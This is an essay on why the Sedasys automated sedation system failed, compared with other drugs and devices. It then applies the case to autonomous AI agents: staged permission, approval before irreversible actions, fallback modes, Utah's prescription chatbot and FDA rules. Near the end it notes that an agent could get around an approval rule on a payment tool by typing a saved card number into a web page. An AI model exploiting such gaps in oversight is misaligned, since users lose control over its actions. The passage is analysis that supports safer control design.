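Remimazolam is a benzodiazepine, like midazolam, but enzymes in the tissues break it down so quickly that its blood level halves within seven or eight minutes even after a two-hour infusion. Flumazenil can reverse its effects. Its developers first targeted colonoscopy in the United States. The FDA approved it in July 2020 for procedures lasting up to 30 minutes, and the label specifies training in procedural sedation, not general anaesthesia.

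Remimazolam is therefore close to the experiment that Ethicon never got to run, because it offers fast recovery and nurses can give it without needing an anaesthesia professional on site. Its approval also suggests that anaesthetists can't block every rival at the FDA, though they had less to object to in a drug with an antidote.

If the on-site rule ruined Sedasys, remimazolam should have spread quickly through clinics without anaesthesia staff. It should have struggled if money was the main obstacle, because it costs more than generic midazolam and brings the unit no anaesthesia fee. It is unclear how widely endoscopy units use it. American centres are still short of anaesthesia staff, so remimazolam has evidently not solved that problem, but the shortage doesn't show how well the drug sells.

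### The cases side by side

In the table, "fits" means the explanation predicts what happened, "partly" means it accounts for some of the outcome, and "against" means it predicts something else.

| Case | What happened | Thin safety evidence | Professional opposition | Approval conditions | Poor fit with the work | Little gain to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedasys in Canada and Europe | Approved in 2010; sales probably tiny or nil | Against | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
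| End-tidal control | Sold in 101 countries, then in the US | Against | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Target-controlled infusion | Routine abroad; never approved in the US | Partly | Against | Fits | Against | Partly |
| BIS-guided loops | Little market anywhere | Partly | Against | Partly | Partly | Fits |
| Automated insulin delivery | Sells widely | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Fospropofol | Restricted to specialists, then discontinued | Unclear | Unclear | Fits | Fits | Fits |
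| Remimazolam | Approved without that restriction; uptake unclear | Unclear | Against | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Counting the cells would be a mistake, because five factors that can each be present or absent allow 32 combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them. The cases also differ from Sedasys in several ways at once. End-tidal control, for example, has an anaesthetist in the room, a patient on a ventilator, a drug that fresh gas can wash out, a direct measurement and a saving for the hospital, so one cannot tell from its success which of these mattered. Target-controlled infusion comes closest to isolating one factor, the regulator, but American and European hospitals differ in other ways too.

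### Which explanations survive

The explanation that buyers gained little holds up best, since no case clearly contradicts it. But it is also the easiest to fit to the facts afterwards. If BIS-guided loops had sold, someone could have credited the work they save. The explanation is more convincing where the gain could be calculated in advance, as it could for Sedasys. Target-controlled infusion shows that the maker's gain matters too.

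The explanation based on approval conditions also holds up, but mainly in combination with the financial one. Regulation made a great difference to target-controlled infusion and probably to fospropofol. The on-site rule hurt Sedasys by removing the saving for clinics, but it can't explain why hospitals that already had anaesthetists on site didn't buy the system.

Thin safety evidence explains the stall only through those conditions. Doubts about Sedasys's safety mattered because they led to the on-site rule and the follow-up studies. The FDA accepted a much smaller trial for end-tidal control because someone could rescue the patient.

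Professional opposition does not explain every failure. BIS-guided loops and target-controlled infusion both left anaesthetists in charge, yet the loops did not sell anywhere and target-controlled infusion did not reach the United States. Opposition may still have held back products that take work away from anaesthetists, since none of the products considered here is known to have succeeded by doing so. But the FDA restricted both Sedasys and fospropofol, so in neither case can we separate the effect of the profession's resistance from that of the regulator's caution.

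A poor fit with the work helps to explain why fospropofol, and perhaps the BIS-guided loops, stalled. For Sedasys it looks like a secondary cause, because the nurses in Seattle kept using its dosing rules after the machine was gone. It may have mattered more in units accustomed to deep sedation.

More evidence could still settle some of these disputes. Sales of remimazolam to clinics without anaesthesia staff would help show whether the on-site rule or money mattered more, especially if only some insurers paid clinics extra for using it. Ethicon's sales files would show whether it ever offered Sedasys in Canada or Europe, and which American hospitals turned it down. The minutes of those hospitals' purchasing committees would be the best evidence on whether anaesthetists blocked it. Sedasys use in units that had switched from deep sedation would test the explanation that it was a poor fit,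 because Seattle had switched from midazolam. Settling the dispute over target-controlled infusion would require a company to apply to the FDA again. If the agency approved the pumps and American hospitals bought them, regulation and the cost of applying would account for most of the 30-year gap.

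## What the case implies for AI systems that take hard-to-reverse actions

The dispute over Sedasys was about when a machine may take an action that nobody can undo, and who has to be nearby when it does. Sedasys ran on fixed rules and did not learn from its patients, so it would hardly be called AI today. But regulators and companies now face the same questions with chatbots that renew prescriptions and with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves and can spend money, delete files or send messages. One could conclude from Sedasys that permission should come in stages, that too much caution prevents anyone from ever showing that a useful system works, or that the case is too unusual to teach much about AI.

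### What writers on AI have made of Sedasys

In an essay on AI in anaesthesia for the doctors' commentary site KevinMD (2024), anaesthesiologist Matthew Sherrer and health care consultant Martin Nowak suggest that Ethicon contributed to Sedasys's failure by marketing it as a replacement for anaesthesia professionals. They contrast this with Edwards Lifesciences, which markets its software for predicting low blood pressure during surgery as an aid to clinicians.

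This is plausible but incomplete, because BIS-guided loops also left the anaesthetist in charge and hardly sold. When Sherrer and Nowak wrote, Becton, Dickinson was spending $4.2 billion to buy the Edwards division that makes the software, and it already owned a widely used brand of infusion pump. They imagine the company connecting the two, so that the software would treat low blood pressure as well as predict it. A product that began by giving advice could then start to act on its own without the FDA ever making a single large decision about it, as it had to for Sedasys.

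A review, *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia*, argues that Sedasys "illustrates the limitations of AI in anesthesia" because it could not manage deep sedation or treat a blocked airway. But the review groups Sedasys with systems that use machine learning to hold a target depth, which Sedasys did not do. Ethicon itself had also asked for the limit on depth. A better algorithm would not have enabled Sedasys to treat a blocked airway, because the machine had no physical means of lifting a patient's chin. Other AI systems may also be able to choose the right action without being able to repair the damage from a wrong one.

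### The argument for permission in stages

The FDA approved Sedasys without knowing how often it would endanger patients. On its own, the machine could only reduce the infusion, not increase it. Staff who could rescue a patient were close by, and the agency would relax its rules only after seeing more evidence.

A little arithmetic shows why this approach is attractive. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, H the harm if nobody corrects it, and r the chance that someone corrects it in time. If a person has to approve each action first, and catches a fraction d of the wrong ones, approval prevents an average harm of:

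d × p × (1 − r) × H

Approval is worth having when this exceeds its cost, c. Nobody knows p for a new system, but after n actions without an error, the rule of three puts it below about 3/n. Even on that pessimistic figure, approval stops being worth its cost once:

n > 3 × d × (1 − r) × H ÷ c

The amounts below are invented, and d is 0.9 throughout.

| Action | Harm if uncorrected | Chance of correction | Cost of asking | Error-free actions needed |
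|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, usually refundable | $500 | 80% | $0.10 | 2,700 |
| Purchase, no refunds | $500 | 0% | $0.10 | 13,500 |
| Drug dose that could kill, no rescuer | $10 million | 0% | $5 | 5.4 million |
| Same dose, skilled rescuer present | $10 million | 99.9% | $5 | 5,400 |

In the last two rows, the rescuer reduces the evidence needed by a factor of a thousand. This is the best argument for keeping a rescuer available, and it helps explain why the FDA could approve end-tidal control based on a small trial.

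Some researchers want to license medical AI in a similar way. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a proposal modelled on the training of doctors. An AI system would first pass tests of defined skills, equivalent to national board exams. It would then work under supervision at accredited centres, in a kind of "residency". Its licence would specify which services it could provide, to which patients and with how much autonomy.

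A licence with several grades of autonomy would have suited Sedasys. Ethicon instead faced one very large step, from requiring a specialist in the building to requiring none. An intermediate grade might, for example, have let a clinic with a strong record use the machine with a paramedic on site, and treating patients there would have added to the evidence.

Engineers already have terms for the stages. In *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation*, which covers devices that stimulate the brain or nerves, Marks, van Rheede and colleagues (2025) describe a human as "in the loop" when a person makes every change to the treatment, and "on the loop" when a clinician sets the target and limits and the device makes changes within them. They stress that staff who are on the loop have to act less often but are just as responsible. Staff also need an accurate picture of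 what the device is doing, which is harder to maintain when they rarely adjust it.

### The argument that caution has costs

People have little reason to use a system that takes as much work to supervise as it saves, and with few users it can't build up the record that would justify less supervision. Sedasys fits this description fairly well, since one of its two follow-up studies enrolled only 51 patients.

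People also come to harm while waiting for a service that a machine could provide. In Axios' *Future of Health Care*, the founders of Doctronic, the company behind an AI prescribing scheme in Utah, argue that the biggest danger is to keep depending on a health system that has too little capacity for its patients and will go on having too little. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the shortage is real. Axios also cites a reply in the medical journal JAMA that accepts that AI will help with shortages but argues that autonomous agents need better oversight.

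Supervision can also lose its value while still taking time. *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia* (Seger and Cannesson, 2020) discusses software that alerts clinicians but leaves the action to them. Such software relies on human attention, which constant alarms wear down. This lowers d in the formula above. If a tired user catches 10% of wrong actions instead of 90%, approval prevents only a ninth as much harm but takes just as much time. A rule that requires approval for every action may therefore protect people less than one that requires it rarely.

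Some of the caution may be self-interested. Seger and Cannesson compare resistance to automation in their own specialty with the laws that once required margarine makers to dye their product pink, which protected butter sales. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), a draft law for American states to adopt, goes much further. It would declare that states must not regulate medical AI to protect the income of human professionals. It would also create a board to license autonomous systems and require a two-thirds majority for any rule restricting what those systems may do.

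The two-thirds requirement seems unwise because four members of a nine-person board could block a restriction even after patients had been hurt. A regulator can safely give permission early only if it can withdraw it quickly. Sedasys also shows how hard it is to tell protectionism from honest concern.

The Sedasys case supports only the claim that the cost of supervision per patient has to fall as a system's record improves, for example by having one anaesthetist cover several rooms. It doesn't prove that supervision was the main obstacle, since hospitals that could have met the on-site rule cheaply didn't buy the machine either.

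### How far the comparison with AI holds

One supervisor can cover many rooms only if they don't all have emergencies at once. Suppose one person watches 100 AI agents, each of which needs help 0.1% of the time. If the agents fail independently, two or more need help at the same moment only about 0.5% of the time. If they are copies of one model and an unusual event makes them all fail, the supervisor has 100 emergencies at once.

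This is one of several ways a general AI agent differs from Sedasys. A chatbot that renews prescriptions falls somewhere between the two.

| Feature | Sedasys | Prescription chatbot | General AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | More, less or no propofol | Renew a drug or not | Whatever its software tools allow |
| Information | A few body signals and a handset | Mainly a chat with the patient | Text, files and web pages, some written to deceive it |
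| Main way to fail | Breathing stops | Patient gets an unsuitable drug | No complete list |
| Time to notice | Seconds to minutes | Days to months | From seconds to never |
| Who can rescue | The team and an on-site specialist | A pharmacist or doctor, if someone notices | Sometimes nobody |
| Effect of a shared fault | A handful of hospitals | Every user of the service | Possibly millions of users |

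Clear signals matter a great deal to systems that act on their own. Rokach found that about 2% of all registered trials of medical AI tested semi-autonomous or closed-loop systems. These trials were concentrated where the software could follow one steady measurement, such as blood sugar or depth of anaesthesia, and ten of them involved anaesthesia or sedation. An AI agent that arranges someone's travel or tidies a company's files has no comparable measurement to follow.

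A machine with only one possible response can act wrongly even when its signal is good. Seger and Cannesson describe an imaginary ventilator that adjusts a patient's breathing to keep exhaled carbon dioxide on target. If the reading changes because of a clot in the lungs or a misplaced tube, adjusting the ventilation is the wrong treatment, and the machine cannot provide the right one. A general AI agent has more options, but it can also respond to a change in a number or message without understanding the cause.

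The evidence is also harder to gather. A clean record in colonoscopy is weak evidence of safety in heart surgery, and an agent's clean record on one kind of task is likewise weak evidence about another. By the rule of three, an agent with 500 quite different kinds of task would need 1.5 million error-free runs to rule out an error rate above 1 in 1,000 for each kind. Medical AI trials are typically far smaller, with a median enrolment of 193 according to Rokach. Even if the AI had treated every participant, a trial of that size could rule out only a rate of serious harm above about 1 in 64.

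A company can test an AI agent on a million simulated tasks without endangering anyone, whereas Ethicon had to recruit a patient for every colonoscopy in its trials. But simulations are less realistic than trials with patients, and a simulated inbox may not contain the strange message that causes trouble in a real one.

Evidence also goes out of date when the system changes. Sedasys followed the same rules throughout its use in hospitals, apart from any updates the FDA had approved. Rokach warns that trials of AI, by contrast, often test a "moving target" because developers retrain and update their systems. The anaesthetic software on trial in surgical abortions, for example, keeps adapting to patients' responses. If its behaviour changes after the trial, part of its safety record will come from a version no longer in use.

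Sedasys machines had shared faults too, such as the one in their wireless driver, but oversedation affected one patient at a time, with a team in the room. When many medical products depend on one company's AI model, an update to that model can change all of them at once. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is asking how device makers should detect and assess such changes. It has also suggested that AI developers could voluntarily file confidential information about a model, which the agency could use when it reviews devices built on that model.

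Releasing each new version to a small share of users first would help, because a fault would do limited damage and supervisors could cope with it. This is staged permission again, applied to versions instead of hospitals. It would not catch a fault that appears only on a particular date or after a change in the outside world.

The most serious difference is that there is no rescuer. Nobody can recall a confidential email once a stranger has read it, and money sent to a fraudster may be gone within an hour. In the formula, r is then zero and the evidence needed becomes very large. But software designers can often make an action reversible, which nobody could do with propofol. A bank can hold a payment for a day, a file system can keep deleted files for a month, and an email program can delay sending. An AI agent whose actions can be reversed in these ways is easier to make safe than Sedasys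 was.

So it would be a mistake to copy the FDA's numbers for Sedasys, or to assume that a short list of alarms could cover everything an agent might do wrong. The argument for staged permission applies better to AI agents, because it depends on how bad an error is, who can correct it and how much anyone knows about how often it happens. Those questions apply to any machine, although the answers are often worse for general agents.

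### When stopping is dangerous

Staged permission depends on one direction of action being safer than the other. In sedation, the safer direction is usually less propofol, though giving less can be dangerous if the patient wakes and moves suddenly during the procedure.

In other work, stopping may be the worse error.

| Task | What can happen if the system stops | A safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
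| Sedation for colonoscopy | Patient wakes in discomfort | Stop the drug and tell the team |
| General anaesthesia | Patient wakes during surgery | Keep a safe dose going and call the anaesthetist |
| Insulin delivery | Blood sugar rises dangerously over several hours | Return to a preset basic rate and alert the wearer |
| Renewing a long-term drug | Patient runs out, and the illness returns | Give a short supply and book a doctor |
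| Robotic surgery | A cut blood vessel keeps bleeding | Hold the instruments still and hand over to the surgeon |
| Moving a company's records | Records end up split between two places | Keep the originals until the copy is complete |

In each case, the right fallback depends on when the system fails. Marks and colleagues therefore distinguish fallback modes, which start when a signal takes an unexpected value, from emergency stops. A designer who provides only an emergency stop assumes that it is safe for the system to do nothing.

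A useful test is to ask whether someone could still correct a wrong action, or a failure to act, the next day. For a payment that isn't urgent, waiting is nearly always better. For a flood warning, waiting for approval at three in the morning could do more harm than sending a false alarm. If both errors are irreversible, neither acting nor waiting is a safe default, and the system needs either a person who can answer quickly or a very strong track record.

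### American rules for autonomous medical devices

The FDA already regulates many devices that act without a person. An FDA presentation from August 2026 defines autonomous medical devices as ones that perform tasks or make decisions "with limited or no human intervention". Its examples include insulin pumps, implants that correct abnormal heart rhythms and surgical robots with some autonomous features.

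The following month, the agency published 50 pages of draft guidance on what companies should submit before selling a robot that assists a surgeon (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). The guidance covers delays between command and movement, control of the instruments, software, cybersecurity, clinical data and training. Much of this, particularly the attention to training, would have been familiar to Ethicon.

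The FDA was still gathering opinions on autonomy itself. It scheduled a public workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 on robots that act autonomously or that surgeons operate remotely. According to the notice, FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), the agency wanted to learn from users' experience and improve how it weighs benefits against risks. By then it had authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

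Industry and patient groups have asked for narrower cybersecurity requirements in the draft and clearer advice on animal tests and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA plans to finish the guidance in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, and to draft advice on generative AI.

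The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI comes closer to the problem Sedasys raised. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes a possible process in which a company tests a system's competence on benchmarks, confirms it with clinical evidence, and then monitors the system as closely as the risk requires. Arnold & Porter note that the agency has also asked about AI agents that take several steps by themselves and use outside tools. This is a better order of events than the one Ethicon faced, since the FDA published its general advice on closed-loop devices seven years after Sedasys left the market.

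At the same time, the agency has relaxed its rules for software that advises doctors. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) warns that many tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories could now reach clinics without FDA review. Lighter rules make sense if a doctor really checks the advice, but less so if the doctor approves whatever appears on the screen, because the software is then making the decision without having met the standard for doing so.

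### Utah's prescription chatbot

Utah offers the clearest current test of these arguments. In January 2026 it began a pilot with Doctronic and became the first American state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal laws do not allow this, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

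The chatbot assesses patients and recommends renewals of nearly 200 drugs for long-term conditions. An opinion article reproduced in Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* (2026) says Utah plans to phase out doctors' review of each case. In late April, the state's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, which it said it had learned about only after launch. It warned that going ahead without proper clinical oversight "potentially places Utah citizens at risk". In July, the board still wanted the pilot halted.

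On paper this is staged permission, with doctors checking the early decisions and stepping back later. It also starts with a fairly safe task. Penn LDI's *U.S. AI Boom Could Cause Health Care Costs to Soar* concedes that renewing a stable patient's drugs is less risky than diagnosis or surgery, but argues that independent prescribing is "a threshold no one has ever crossed". That is true of the legal authority to prescribe, but insulin pumps have for years changed doses of a potentially lethal drug without a professional approving each change.

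The pilot's weak point is measuring harm. When a Sedasys patient stopped breathing, everyone in the room knew within a minute or two. A patient whose kidneys have deteriorated may take an unsuitable drug for months before anyone connects the harm with the renewal, and may end up in a hospital where the staff have never heard of the pilot. Doctors reviewing the renewals can usefully count those they would have refused, but that count leaves out harm from renewals they also wrongly judged safe.

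The number of reviews matters too. If doctors checked 250 renewals of one kind of drug and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 83. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 reviews of each kind without a mistake. Pooling all the drugs would reach 3,000 much sooner, but a fault that affected one rare drug could easily go unnoticed.

Utah has moved much faster than the FDA did with Sedasys. Some of the difference is justified because a bad prescription renewal usually takes days or weeks to cause harm, which gives a pharmacist or doctor time to catch it. The state could strengthen its case by tracking patients' hospital admissions after renewals, comparing them with those of similar patients who saw a doctor, and announcing in advance what results would end the pilot. The state would also have been wise to involve the licensing board before the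 launch. Ethicon never won the main anaesthesia society's support, but the society knew about Sedasys in advance.

### Agents that buy, delete and send

AI companies have adopted a simple form of staged permission for agents that work on a user's computer. When OpenAI announced Operator, a web-browsing agent, in January 2025, it said the agent should ask for approval before a significant step such as placing an order or sending an email. That August, Anthropic similarly required a version of its Claude model that worked in the Chrome browser to ask before publishing something, making a purchase or sharing personal data.

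These rules sensibly require approval at the last moment when it can still prevent harm. A user need not approve every click while an agent compares flights, only the booking. But the kind of action is a rough guide to whether anyone can undo it. A deleted file can be restored only if another copy exists, and a refundable hotel booking is easier to reverse than a tactless message to an employer, even though the message costs nothing to send. A better rule would depend on whether someone could undo the action and would notice in time to do so.

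It also matters whether the agent has learned to ask or the software makes it ask. Suppose that an agent asks 99% of the time when it should. Over 100 such actions, the chance that it goes ahead at least once without asking is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A payment system that releases money only after the user confirms avoids this problem, as long as the agent can't give the confirmation itself. The user may still approve a bad purchase out of habit, so the system should request confirmation rarely and state plainly what will happen.

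Sedasys had firm limits of this kind, but the extra-dose button made it possible to get around the cap on the initial infusion. Each limit looked reasonable by itself, but using both routes together was dangerous. An AI agent has the same gap if it needs approval to use a payment tool but can type a saved card number into a web page without approval.
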